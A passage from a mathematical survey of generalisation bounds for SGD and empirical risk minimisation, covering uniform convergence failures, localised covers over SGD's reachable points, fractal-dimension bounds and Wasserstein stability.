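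f(w; V) = max{ ½, max over v in V of ⟨v, w⟩ }.

At a vector v in W, the loss is 1 if V contains v and ½ otherwise, so the population risk at v is ¾. The origin attains the lowest possible risk, ½. A given v is missing from all n subsets with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If n ≤ d/6, W contains enough vectors that, with probability above ½, at least one is missing from every subset. Such a vector is an empirical minimiser with excess risk ¼.

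The same construction shows that the covering bound has the right rate. The empirical risk at each v is a rescaled average of n coin flips, and the largest deviation among 2^(d/6) such averages is of order √(d/n). Convexity therefore does not improve uniform convergence in the worst case. Smoothness does not help either, since a version with rounded corners still has an excess risk of 1/128, compared with ¼ for the original. Feldman also shows that adding an ℓ₁ penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, does not prevent the failure. For convex losses that are bounded but not Lipschitz, some empirical minimisers fail for every n, even with only two parameters.

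The worst excess risk of empirical minimisers is somewhat smaller than the bound uniform convergence gives. Feldman proved only a lower bound of order d/n + 1/√n on this risk, and left open whether it could be as large as √(d/n). Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* that d/n + 1/√n is the correct rate up to logarithms.

Their proof improves step 2 of the covering argument. Let w\* be the best parameters, and suppose that they lie inside the ball, so that the gradient of F at w\* is zero. For each example, consider how far the loss at w lies above its tangent at w\*:

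D(w; z) = f(w; z) − f(w\*; z) − ⟨∇f(w\*; z), w − w\*⟩.

Convexity makes D non-negative, and the expected value of D equals the excess risk of w. If that excess is 2s, the average of D over the sample falls below s with probability at most exp(−c·sn) for some constant c. Hoeffding's inequality would give only exp(−c·s²n). Carmon and colleagues compare this to distinguishing a coin with bias s from one with bias 2s, which takes about 1/s flips, whereas distinguishing ½ − s from ½ + s takes about 1/s². A union bound over a cover then requires n of order d/s instead of d/s². The tangents are linear, so their sampling error is of order 1/√n and does not depend on d.

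The table sets constants to 1, ignores logarithms and takes n = 50,000, for convex Lipschitz losses in general.

| What the bound covers | Rate | d = 500 | d = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at every w | √(d/n) | 0.1 | above 1 |
| Excess risk of every empirical minimiser | d/n + 1/√n | 0.014 | above 1 |
| Excess risk of a regularised minimiser or one-pass SGD | 1/√n | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

The actual constants for the middle row are much larger. For losses between −1 and 1 and n = 50,000, the explicit theorem of Carmon and colleagues cannot guarantee an excess risk below about 1.1, so the theorem is useful for its rate rather than its numerical bound.

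In Feldman's construction the origin is also an empirical minimiser, and it generalises perfectly, but other convex problems can have no good empirical minimiser. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs a convex Lipschitz problem with d = 6n in which, with probability at least ½, *every* w whose empirical risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess risk above a fixed constant.

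Burla and Livni achieve this by dividing the parameters into two blocks. A linear term pushes the first block towards a vector that records which examples are in the sample. A convex coupling term then makes the loss smallest when the second block points in a direction that is bad for that sample. Tilting Feldman's loss slightly towards a bad direction would not work, because the bad direction depends on the sample. A random tilt would not work either, since linear losses converge uniformly in any dimension. Burla and Livni's loss is strongly convex with μ = n^(−3/2), so the minimiser is unique. This is consistent with the bound 2L²/(μn), which equals 2L²√n for this μ and is therefore vacuous.

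It follows that full-batch gradient descent has constant excess risk on some problems of this kind once ηT reaches order n^(3/2), because it then minimises the empirical risk too accurately. For n = 50,000, n^(3/2) is about 11 million. On the same problems, one-pass SGD still has excess risk of order 1/√n, as does a regularised minimiser, whose empirical risk is within order 1/√n of the minimum. For accuracies between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), nobody knows whether all solutions can have constant excess risk on the same problem.

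### Uniform convergence of gradients

Results about empirical minimisers are of little use for non-convex losses, where SGD may not come near one. As in the stability analysis, one can bound gradients instead. The population gradient satisfies

‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ ‖∇F̂(w)‖ + ‖∇F(w) − ∇F̂(w)‖,

so it is enough to bound the last term over the whole domain. For smooth losses the covering argument works for gradients too, with β in the role of L, and gives order √(d/n).

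Lei's stability analysis gave a bound on the population gradient of order n^(−1/6), independent of d, but only for less than one pass over the data. With constants of 1 and n = 50,000, the uniform convergence bound √(d/n) is smaller when d is below about 1,360. It also holds for any number of training steps, so training can continue until the empirical gradient is as small as the method permits.

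Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, remove the dimension from the bound for smooth losses that depend on w only through ⟨w, x⟩. One example is (σ(⟨w, x⟩) − y)², where σ is the logistic function and y is 0 or 1. Unlike the logistic loss, this loss is not convex. Its gradient is x times a scalar that depends on w only through ⟨w, x⟩, so the Rademacher argument for linear predictors gives a rate of order 1/√n in any dimension.

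For this loss, a small population gradient also guarantees a small excess risk, provided that the expected value of y given x is σ(⟨w\*, x⟩) for some w\* in the ball. The excess risk of w is then the expected value of (σ(⟨w, x⟩) − σ(⟨w\*, x⟩))². If the slope of σ lies between c and C on the relevant range, multiplying ∇F(w) by w − w\* shows that

F(w) − F(w\*) ≤ (CR/c) ‖∇F(w)‖

for inputs of length at most 1. Any method that reaches an empirical gradient of order 1/√n therefore has an excess risk of order 1/√n, after any number of passes. The constant CR/c is 1.3 for R = 1 but about 55,000 for R = 10, because the logistic curve is almost flat far from zero. Foster and colleagues also bound the excess risk by the squared gradient, which gives order d/n when the inputs spread evenly over all directions. Both inequalities are conditions on the population risk alone. The stability bound under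 the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition required it of the empirical risk, where random fluctuations can create extra stationary points.

When the loss has kinks, the rate at which its gradients converge uniformly can again depend on the dimension. The loss max(0, −y⟨w, x⟩) is convex, and its values converge uniformly at the rate 1/√n in any dimension. Its gradient is −yx when w misclassifies x and zero otherwise. If d ≥ n, even inputs that are very close together can be arranged so that every subset of them is exactly the set that some w misclassifies. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of the gradients that corresponds to a rate of √(d/n). They obtain a rate independent of the dimension by considering only those w for which few inputs lie near the boundary ⟨w, x⟩ = 0. If at most a fraction √γ of the inputs lie within a relative distance γ of the boundary, the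 rate is n^(−1/12), which is still about 0.4 for n = 50,000.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Graphical Convergence of Subgradients in Nonconvex Optimization and Learning*, instead compare the gradients of Moreau envelopes, the smoothed functions from the previous section. Suppose F is |w| and F̂ is |w − 0.01|. The two functions are never more than 0.01 apart, but between 0 and 0.01 their slopes are 1 and −1. The slopes of their Moreau envelopes differ only slightly. For ρ-weakly convex losses, they show that the gradients of the two envelopes differ by at most order L√(d/n) over the whole ball, up to logarithms. A point where the empirical envelope has a small gradient is then close to a nearly stationary point of F. Making the empirical envelope's gradient much smaller than √(d/n) does not improve this guarantee, so the bound can serve as a stopping rule.

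If the loss depends on w only through a linear predictor, the rate is n^(−1/4), or 0.07 here, and does not depend on d. F and F̂ then differ by at most order 1/√n everywhere, and the gradients of their envelopes differ by at most the order of that bound's square root, for the same reason as in Lei's bound. Davis and Drusvyatskiy leave open whether the rate can be improved to 1/√n.

### Uniform convergence over the networks SGD returns

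The failures so far involve parameters that a good method might never produce. One remedy is to restrict the set to parameters that SGD does produce, as Park and colleagues do with a cover of the points SGD can reach. Nagarajan and Kolter (*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, 2019) argue that even restricting to the smallest such set may not be enough.

They let the theorist discard any collection of training sets with total probability δ and keep only the models the algorithm learns from the rest. The tightest uniform bound is the largest absolute gap between the expected loss of any of these models and its average loss on any of the remaining training sets. Their first example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part drawn from a Gaussian in D dimensions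 with expected squared length 32. The algorithm starts with zero weights and adds y times each input to them.

On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random number with standard deviation of about 32√(n/D), or about 1 for D = 1,000n, so almost every prediction is correct. For a training input, the weights also contain a copy of that input's noise, which adds about 32y and brings the output to about 36y. Reversing the noise part of every training input while keeping the labels changes the output to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every example wrong.

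The reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original. Discarding a fraction δ ≤ ¼ of samples therefore removes a member from at most half of the pairs, so some sample remains together with its reversed version. The model learned from that sample has a test error near zero but an error of 1 on the reversed version, so the tightest uniform bound is close to 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. They placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units by SGD on about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. Test error fell roughly like 1/√n. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point. In an experiment on MNIST with batches of one example, test error fell like n^(−0.43), while two published bounds based on weight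 norms grew at least like n^0.68. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that the argument has limits. It does not rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this disclaimer. It also concerns only one algorithm on one distribution. In binary classification, uniform convergence is necessary for learning under every distribution, but it can still fail to explain a particular case, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out.

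The argument's most important limit is that it needs a two-sided bound. The pair it uses has an empirical risk of 1 and a population risk near 0, and this gap is harmless because the model does better on new data than on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques bound the gap in both directions, and that even PAC-Bayesian bounds, which are usually stated in one direction, have the same problem.

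In later work on linear regression, *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) confirms that ordinary uniform bounds fail in its setting, then takes the largest population risk over only the low-norm predictors that fit the sample perfectly. A model learned from one sample is excluded on any other sample it misfits, which removes the pairs that defeat two-sided bounds. This is enough to prove that the risk of the lowest-norm perfect fit approaches the best possible risk. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the approach to any set of linear predictors on Gaussian data, with a bound based on the set's Gaussian width, a measure of its size. Neither result covers deep networks.

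Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the learned model lies in no suitable set and apply uniform convergence to a substitute q. The gap of the learned model w is

[F(w) − F(q)] + [F(q) − F̂(q)] + [F̂(q) − F̂(w)].

For linear regression with noisy labels, they take q to be the lowest-norm perfect fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Uniform convergence controls the middle bracket, and the last bracket is the average squared label noise. Bounding the first bracket still requires a separate argument that the fitted noise has little effect on new predictions. In the linear classifier above, we could likewise delete the noise part of the weights and prove a good bound for what remains, but this would not explain why the deleted part was harmless.

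Stability explains it if one averages over the data. Replacing one training example and retraining lowers the output on the removed example from about 36y to about 4y, which is still correct, so its classification error does not change. In other problems, the quality of the fit matters. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) studies bounds that depend on a power of the margin, the distance by which a classifier separates the training data. It proves that, for a linear problem with d much larger than n, such bounds can remain above a constant with probability close to ½, even for the classifier with the largest possible margin.

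## Uniform convergence over the points SGD can reach

The linear classifier of Nagarajan and Kolter adds every training example to its weights, and the effect of each example never shrinks. By contrast, each step of SGD with a constant step size on a strongly convex loss shrinks the effect of earlier steps, so after a while only recent examples matter. Park and colleagues use this to build a localised cover, a finite set of points close to every parameter vector that SGD can reach, rather than to every point in the domain. The size of this cover does not depend on d, and the resulting bound does not grow with the number of steps. The argument also extends to some non-convex losses.

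### Two conditions on the loss

The argument needs two conditions.

- **Weak Lipschitz condition:** there is a function h(w), the same for every example, such that f(w; z) − h(w) is L-Lipschitz in w for every z.
- **Bounded deviation:** at any fixed w, the losses on two examples differ by at most B.

Both conditions restrict only how the loss varies from one example to another. Adding the same regulariser r(w) to every example's loss leaves L unchanged, because h + r can replace h. It also leaves B unchanged, because r(w) cancels from the difference between two losses at the same w. The generalisation gap does not change either, since r contributes equally to F and F̂.

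The squared loss ½‖w − z‖² shows the benefit of subtracting h. Its gradient, w − z, is unbounded on the whole space. The loss equals ½‖w‖² − ⟨w, z⟩ + ½‖z‖², so subtracting h(w) = ½‖w‖² leaves a function whose gradient is −z, and L is then the length of the longest example. For regularised logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, L is 1 however strong the regulariser is, and B equals the radius R of the domain.

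### Why recent examples are enough

Let the loss be μ-strongly convex and β-smooth, and let the domain lie in a ball of radius R around the origin. For a constant step size below 2/β, a step on the same example multiplies the distance between two runs by at most

ρ = √(1 − ημ(2 − ηβ)),

which is less than 1. For η up to 1/β, one can use the slightly smaller factor 1 − ημ from the stability analysis instead.

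Now take a run that has made t steps and go back τ steps. Start another run at the origin at that moment, and let it use the same examples as the original run from then on. The two runs begin at most R apart, so they end at most ρ^τ·R apart. Setting

τ = log(2LRn)/log(1/ρ),

rounded up, makes this distance at most 1/(2Ln). The endpoint of the run from the origin depends only on the last τ picks, and there are n^τ ways to pick τ times from n examples. So at most n^τ points cover everything SGD can reach after τ or more steps, from any starting point and with any order of picks.

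The classical covering argument requires points that are fixed before the data are seen, so it does not apply directly to points that SGD computes from training examples. The following proof uses the fact that each point depends on only a few of those examples.

1. Fix a sequence of τ indices. The endpoint it produces depends on at most τ examples and is independent of all the others.
2. The examples it depends on make up at most a fraction τ/n of the empirical average. Bounded deviation limits their contribution to the gap to Bτ/n.
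3. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to the remaining examples, with failure probability δ/n^τ for each sequence.
4. Moving from the endpoint to SGD's actual parameters changes the gap by at most 2L · 1/(2Ln) = 1/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ,

|F(wₜ) − F̂(wₜ)| ≤ (Bτ + 1)/n + B√((τ log n + log(2/δ))/(2n))

for every starting point, every t ≥ τ and every order of picks at once. As with the classical cover, the bound therefore still holds if a practitioner chooses the stopping time, the best of several runs or even the next example by looking at the losses.

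The convex loss of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, ½ Σᵢ αᵢwᵢ² with random bits αᵢ, shows how uniform convergence over the points SGD can reach differs from uniform convergence over the unit ball. Adding a regulariser with μ = 1/9 does not change the gap of ¼ at their bad unit vector. But with η = 0.9, each SGD step multiplies every coordinate by 0.9 if its bit is zero and by 0 if its bit is one, so even a run that starts at the bad vector is within about 0.00001 of the origin after 110 steps. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the localised bound is 0.056 in any dimension.

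### One run with a fixed order, and short runs

Most of the bound pays for the freedom to choose the order of the examples after seeing them. If the starting point, the order and the number of steps do not depend on the data, only one sequence of τ picks matters, and the bound improves to

(Bτ + 1)/n + B√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

This bound covers ordinary SGD with random picks, but not a stopping time chosen by looking at the loss. When SGD repeats one shuffled order in every pass, there are only n different windows of τ consecutive picks. Adding only log n to log(2/δ) therefore makes the bound hold for all t ≥ τ simultaneously, which allows the stopping time to depend on the loss.

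Short runs need even fewer assumptions. After t steps the parameters depend on at most t examples, whatever the loss looks like, and therefore

|F(wₜ) − F̂(wₜ)| ≤ Bt/n + B√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

for a fixed order. Bounded deviation alone is enough for this result: the loss may be non-convex, non-smooth and not even Lipschitz. But the bound grows with t and is useless after one pass. For strongly convex smooth losses, it fills in the first τ steps, which the other bounds leave out.

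The sampling term disappears from the expected gap because examples not used to compute a point contribute zero on average. For any number of steps, Park and colleagues obtain (Bτ + 1)/n for the expected gap.

### How large the bounds are

The table uses n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and B = L = R = 1. These values of B, L and R are those of regularised logistic regression on the unit ball.

| ρ | Memory length τ | Any start, order and stopping time | Start, order and stopping time fixed in advance |
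|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 110 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 1,146 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | above 1 | 0.24 |

The running example from the stability sections, with η = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, belongs in the last row. Its expected gap was at most 0.004 by the stability bound and is at most 0.23 by the localised bound. The localised bound is weaker here because it depends on how many examples have influenced the parameters, but not on how small each influence was. For example, halving the step size leaves the stability bound unchanged but roughly doubles τ.

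The bound in the third column falls below 1 only if the memory is shorter than about 6,900 steps, which requires ημ to exceed about 0.0017. People often train image classifiers with a step size of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005. These settings give an ημ of 0.00005, so even if the loss were otherwise convex, the memory would be about 230,000 steps, or more than four passes over the data.

A classical cover with the same constants gives 0.11 for about 160 parameters, so the localised cover gives a smaller bound for larger models when ρ = 0.9. For logistic regression, the Rademacher bound for linear predictors is a better choice than either cover, since it was 0.015 in any dimension. The case for localised covers depends on losses that are non-convex and have no simple linear structure.

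### Losses made of strongly convex pieces

A piecewise strongly convex loss equals one of P strongly convex, smooth functions on each of P regions, and the regions may differ from one example to the next. The regularised hinge loss has two pieces, one on each side of the kink. A ReLU network with one trained layer of K units, squared loss and a regulariser has at most 2^K regions, because each unit is either on or off for a given input. Inside each region the output is linear in the trained weights, so the regularised loss is strongly convex there.

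Two runs in different regions can move apart even when they use the same example, so the earlier comparison fails. Park and colleagues fix this by comparing SGD with a sequence that is not itself an SGD run. The sequence starts at the origin τ steps back, as before, and at each step it uses the strongly convex function for the actual run's current region, even if the comparison point lies in a different region. Both sequences then apply the same contractive update, so the distance between them shrinks by the factor ρ. Each comparison sequence is determined by τ examples and τ pieces, so the cover has at most (nP)^τ points.

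The loss need not be exactly of this form. It is enough that its gradient is everywhere within ξ of the gradient of a piecewise strongly convex function. Every step then adds at most ηξ to the distance, and earlier errors shrink along with everything else. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every starting point, order and t ≥ τ,

|F(wₜ) − F̂(wₜ)| ≤ Bτ/n + B√((τ log(nP) + log(2/δ))/(2n)) + 2L( ρ^τ R + ηξ(1 − ρ^τ)/(1 − ρ) ).

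If τ is of order log n and the other constants stay fixed, the rate is

√(log n · log(nP)/n) + ξ.

The bound depends on the number of pieces only through its logarithm. In the table's first row, a million pieces would raise it from 0.11 to 0.17, and a ReLU layer with 100 units would raise it to 0.30. The constant hidden in front of ξ is a bigger problem, because the theorem's last term is about 2Lξ/μ for small steps. A weakly regularised loss therefore needs a very accurate approximation.

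Kinks weaken this bound much less than they weaken the stability bound. For the regularised hinge loss on the unit ball, with η = 1, μ = 0.1 and inputs of length at most 1, the stability bound for strongly convex losses with kinks is about 4.5 and does not shrink with more data. The localised bound is 0.23 for n = 50,000, because the kink only adds a second piece to the loss.

### How many pieces a smooth loss needs

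Any β-smooth loss has an approximation of the required kind. It uses a grid of points dense enough that every w lies within r of one of them. In the cell around each grid point v, it replaces the loss with the tangent at v plus (μ/2)‖w − v‖². The two gradients agree at v and differ by at most (β + μ)r elsewhere in the cell. Therefore, (3(β + μ)R/ξ)^d cells are enough to keep the gradient error to at most ξ.

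Some losses need that many pieces. One is −(β/2)‖w‖², which curves downwards in every direction. Between two points v and w in the same piece, its gradient changes by β‖w − v‖ in the direction opposite to w − v, while the gradient of a μ-strongly convex function changes by at least μ‖w − v‖ along w − v. If the two gradients differ by at most ξ at both points, then (β + μ)‖w − v‖ ≤ 2ξ, so the points are at most 2ξ/(β + μ) apart. Covering the ball with pieces this small takes at least (R(β + μ)/ξ)^d of them.

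The logarithm of this number is proportional to d, so the bound is again the classical rate √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The theorem holds for every smooth loss, but it improves on the classical cover only if the loss has structure that keeps P small. One example is a loss that consists of a smooth function of k coordinates and a strongly convex remainder. It is then enough to partition those k coordinates, so k replaces d in the bound.

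### An example with two basins

Park and colleagues also construct a loss on which worst-case stability fails while the localised bound works. The parameter w lies between 0 and 4, each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the losses are

f(w; 1) = (w − 1)²

f(w; 0) = min{ (w − 1)², ½ + ½(w − 3)² }.

The two branches of the second loss meet at w = 2, so example 0 has one basin around 1 and another around 3, while example 1 has only the basin around 1. SGD starts at a uniformly random point and uses step size η = 1/3. A step on example 0 keeps w in its current basin. A step on example 1 moves w to (w + 2)/3, which is at most 2, so a single step on example 1 brings any run into the basin around 1.

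If the sample consists only of zeros, SGD converges to 1 or to 3 with equal probability. If we replace one of the zeros with a one, SGD will eventually pick it and then converge to 1. The final loss on a test example equal to one averages 2 for the original sample and 0 for the changed sample. Uniform stability after long training is therefore at least 2, however large n is.

For the localised bound, P = 2, ρ = 2/3, B = 8 and L = 2.5. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the memory is 35 steps and the bound is 0.52. The bound falls roughly like log n/√n as n grows.

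The example is only weak evidence against stability in general, because a sample without any ones has probability 2⁻ⁿ. For almost every other sample, both runs end up in the left basin, where the two losses coincide, so a measure of stability averaged over the data would be tiny. The example doesn't require a localised cover either, since there is only one parameter and Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the fraction of zeros, limits the gap to about 0.05 on the whole interval.

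### Multi-index models, support vector machines and K-means

A multi-index model has K weight vectors. Its loss on an example x is a function of the K numbers ⟨w₁, x⟩, …, ⟨w_K, x⟩, plus a regulariser (μ/2)Σⱼ‖wⱼ‖². Park and colleagues divide the range of each number into short intervals and replace the unregularised loss with a tangent in each resulting cell. The number of pieces is then exponential in K instead of d. All the curvature comes from the regulariser, so ρ = |1 − ημ|.

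The resulting bound grows like √(K/n), and the Lipschitz constant, the radius R and the largest input length X enter only through logarithms. The best earlier rate, from Lei, Dogan, Zhou and Kloft (2019), is (KLRX + B)/√n up to logarithms, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the K predictions. It does not require smoothness or depend on ημ.

Which bound is smaller depends on the constants. With K = 10, η = 0.1, μ = 1, n = 50,000 and everything else equal to 1, the explicit theorem gives 0.48, while the older rate, without its constants and logarithms, gives 0.049. With inputs of length 30, they give 0.67 and 1.3. The new bound therefore improves on the older rate for long inputs or steep losses, provided the regulariser is strong enough to keep the memory short.

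Multi-class support vector machines are a special case with one weight vector per class. Their loss compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the other classes. Taking this maximum multiplies the number of pieces by at most K − 1, and the rate stays at √(K/n) up to logarithms. Earlier bounds grew at least linearly in K or in √d.

K-means clustering represents data by K centres, and its loss is the squared distance from an example to the nearest centre. An SGD step moves that centre a fraction 2η of the way towards the example and leaves the others where they are. The step does not contract the distance between two complete sets of centres, so the general theorem does not apply. Each centre, however, forgets all but the last τ examples that moved it. A point of the cover therefore depends on at most Kτ examples, and the bound is

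(BKτ + 1)/n + B√((Kτ log(2n) + log(2/δ))/(2n)).

For n = 50,000, K = 10, η = 0.05 and data in a ball of radius ½, this bound is about 0.41. Its rate, √(K log² n/n), improves on the previous best by a factor of √(log n).

In soft K-means, every example belongs partly to each centre, with weights proportional to exp(−ζ · squared distance). For this problem, Park and colleagues prove the first bound that grows more slowly than K, but its constants are enormous because the contraction factor contains exp(−4ζ(R + 1)²). With ζ = R = 1 and ten centres, the memory exceeds four quadrillion steps even at the best step size. The bound could be informative only when the assignments are very soft or the data lie very close together.

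### Constant steps, small batches and no guarantee of a good model

The argument requires a constant step size. When SGD estimates a mean with steps of 1/t, for example, the last τ of t steps multiply the influence of the iterate they start from by (t − τ)/t. That influence becomes tiny only when τ is close to t, because the sample mean depends equally on every example. The proof also uses one contraction factor for all steps and all pieces, so a single nearly flat piece determines τ for the entire loss.

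Larger batches also weaken the bound. An average of contractive steps is still contractive, and Park and colleagues note that the theory extends to batches. But if each step uses 128 random examples, a memory of 110 steps involves up to 14,080 examples. With n = 50,000 and the constants in the table, the bound for all orders then exceeds 1 even at ρ = 0.9.

None of these results bounds the excess risk for a non-convex loss. If every example had the two-basin loss f(w; 0), half of all runs would end at w = 3. The generalisation gap there would be zero, but the loss would be ½, compared with zero at the bottom of the other basin.

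### The link to fractal dimension

SGD with a constant step size usually keeps moving within a set, which can be a fractal, instead of converging to a point. *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the two losses w²/2 and w²/2 − w and step size η = 2/3. Each step picks one of the losses and moves w to w/3 or to w/3 + 2/3. A run that starts between 0 and 1 is in the left or right third of that interval after one step and in one of four intervals of length 1/9 after two. In the limit, it moves over the middle-thirds Cantor set. The last k picks determine w to within 3⁻ᵏ, and this forgetting of earlier picks is also what makes a localised cover small.

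Mathematicians measure such sets by their Hausdorff dimension. For simple fractals it gives the power at which the number of balls needed to cover the set grows as the balls shrink. The Cantor set has dimension log 2/log 3, about 0.63. More generally, suppose that each of n possible steps shrinks all distances by exactly ρ and that the steps send the domain to regions that do not overlap. The dimension is then

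d_H = log n/log(1/ρ).

If the regions overlap, this formula is only an upper bound. Inserting it into the definition of τ gives, apart from rounding,

τ log n = d_H · log(2LRn).

The logarithm of the classical covering number of a d-dimensional ball has the form d · log(1/radius), so in this case the localised bound is the classical one with the fractal dimension in place of d. For ρ = 0.9 and n = 50,000, the formula gives about 103.

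The use of this dimension predates localised covers. In *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020) modelled SGD as a random process in continuous time and bounded the gap along its path by order √(d_H/n), up to logarithms. They needed continuous time because any finite sequence of points has dimension zero. In their model, noise with heavier tails, meaning more frequent very large jumps, produces paths of lower dimension, so they conclude that such noise should improve generalisation.

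Camuto and colleagues object that continuous-time models usually approximate SGD well only for unrealistically small steps. They analyse the long-run distribution of SGD itself and, for large enough n, bound the gap by a constant times

√( (d_H log²(nL²) + log(13M/δ))/n ).

The constant M measures how strongly the geometry of the set depends on the sample. For regularised least squares with the data divided into n/b batches of size b, d_H is at most log(n/b)/log(1/(1 − ημ)) if the step size is small enough.

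This falls as the batches grow, and for b = n it is zero, because full-batch descent converges to a single point. The gap at that point is generally not zero, so M must account for all of it. Camuto and colleagues acknowledge that M can then become arbitrarily large, so a low dimension alone cannot guarantee a small gap. The localised cover needs no such constant, since each of its points depends on a known, small number of examples. Its bound also holds for finite n and finite training times.

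Camuto and colleagues estimated how much a typical SGD step stretches or shrinks distances in convolutional and fully connected networks. The complexity they computed from this rose with the measured generalisation gap for every architecture they tried. In a regression task on house prices, the complexity fell as the step size grew, as the theory predicts. For classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, they found no clear relation between complexity and step size.

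### Later work on the set SGD explores

Several later papers keep the idea of measuring only the region that training explores, without requiring contraction. According to Wang and colleagues, Sachs and colleagues (2023) apply Rademacher complexity to a class of models determined by both the algorithm and the sample. This brings fractal bounds and bounds for compressed models into one framework. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most bounds of this kind have the form

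√( (complexity of the set + dependence of the set on the data + log(1/δ))/n ).

The complexity can be a fractal dimension, or a quantity computed from the recorded iterates, such as the total length of the shortest network of lines joining them. The dependence term is harder to handle. Dupuis and colleagues (2024) express it through information theory, but Leroux and colleagues call it intractable for practical optimisers. It can be replaced by assuming that the whole trajectory is stable, meaning that if J training examples change, every point selected from the old trajectory has a counterpart on the new one whose loss differs by at most a small constant times J. This removes the intractable term but adds another stability assumption, and such assumptions are hard to prove for non-convex losses.

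Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, study step sizes so large that training stretches distances in some directions while shrinking them in others. The parameters may then move chaotically and still stay within a bounded set. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the logarithms of the factors by which a step stretches distances in different directions, each taken at the worst point of the set and averaged over SGD's random picks. Let j be the largest number of leading terms whose sum is not negative. For j between 1 and d − 1, the sharpness dimension is

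j + (λ₁ + … + λⱼ)/|λⱼ₊₁|.

If one direction stretches by a factor of 1.5 and all others shrink by a factor of 0.9, this dimension is about 4.8 in any ambient dimension of at least 5. If the others shrink by a factor of 0.9999 instead, it is about 4,055. Large networks have mostly near-flat directions, which can keep the dimension high even when only a few directions are unstable.

Tuci and colleagues cover the set with ellipsoids and obtain a bound of order √(dimension/n), up to logarithms. Their main theorem still includes a term for the information the set contains about the sample, but a variant replaces this term with an assumption that the set is stable. The main theorem applies only at sufficiently fine resolution and, like the bound of Camuto and colleagues, describes the limit of long training.

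They tested the dimension on a network with 12,960 parameters, trained on MNIST with 25 combinations of step size and batch size. The dimension tracked the measured gap more closely than the largest stretching factor or the trajectory-based measures did. Dimensions computed from the topology of the trajectory did not track the gap at all. In a larger network with 278,800 parameters the advantage was smaller, and when only the step size or only the batch size varied, several measures did about equally well. These experiments show that the dimension can rank training runs by their gap, but they do not test the numerical value of the bound, because the correlation does not depend on the bound's constants or information term.

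## Which bounds stay fixed as training continues

Strong convexity keeps the stability bound for smooth losses fixed however long training lasts, while most stability bounds for other losses grow with the number of training steps, T. Lower bounds by Zhang and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable for smooth convex losses in general, because a disturbance never fades in a direction without curvature. The growth stops if old disturbances fade as new ones arrive, and strong convexity is only one way to make this happen.

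Localised covers rely on the same forgetting. But on a non-convex loss, two runs that use the same examples can settle in different basins and stay there, so a proof has to show forgetting in the distribution of the parameters rather than in individual runs.

### Comparing two Markov chains

When SGD uses a constant step size and picks training examples independently at random, it is a Markov chain, because the distribution of the next parameters depends only on the current ones. Training on two samples that differ in one example gives two chains. In *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023) bound the distance between these chains using a theorem that Rudolf and Schweizer proved in 2018 for general Markov chains.

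The theorem uses the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of w and w′. This is the smallest value of E‖w − w′‖ over all ways of generating w and w′ together that preserve their individual distributions. Using the same picks in both runs is one such way, but others may give a smaller value. For an L-Lipschitz loss, uniform stability is at most L times the Wasserstein distance.

The theorem has three conditions:

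1. **Contraction.** Start two copies of the chain for the original sample at v and w. After k steps, their distributions are at most Cρᵏ‖v − w‖ apart, with ρ < 1.
2. **A Lyapunov function.** Some function V(w) ≥ 1 measures how far w has strayed. One step on the changed sample takes its expected value from V(w) to at most aV(w) + c, with a < 1. The expected value therefore never exceeds κ, the larger of V(w₀) and c/(1 − a).
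3. **A small one-step difference.** From the same point w, one step on each of the two samples gives distributions at most γV(w) apart. Here γ is of order 1/n.

To combine them, consider runs that take their first i steps on the changed sample and the rest on the original one. Raising i by one changes a single step, which moves the distribution by at most γκ on average, and the steps that follow shrink this difference. Adding up the changes from i = 0 to T − 1 gives

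distance ≤ Cγκ(1 − ρᵀ)/(1 − ρ).

This tends to a limit as T grows, and the limit is of order 1/n if the other constants do not depend on n.

### The three steps for least squares

Take the loss ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)² and suppose that the vector (x, y) has length at most 1. An SGD step is

w → (I − ηxxᵀ)w + ηyx.

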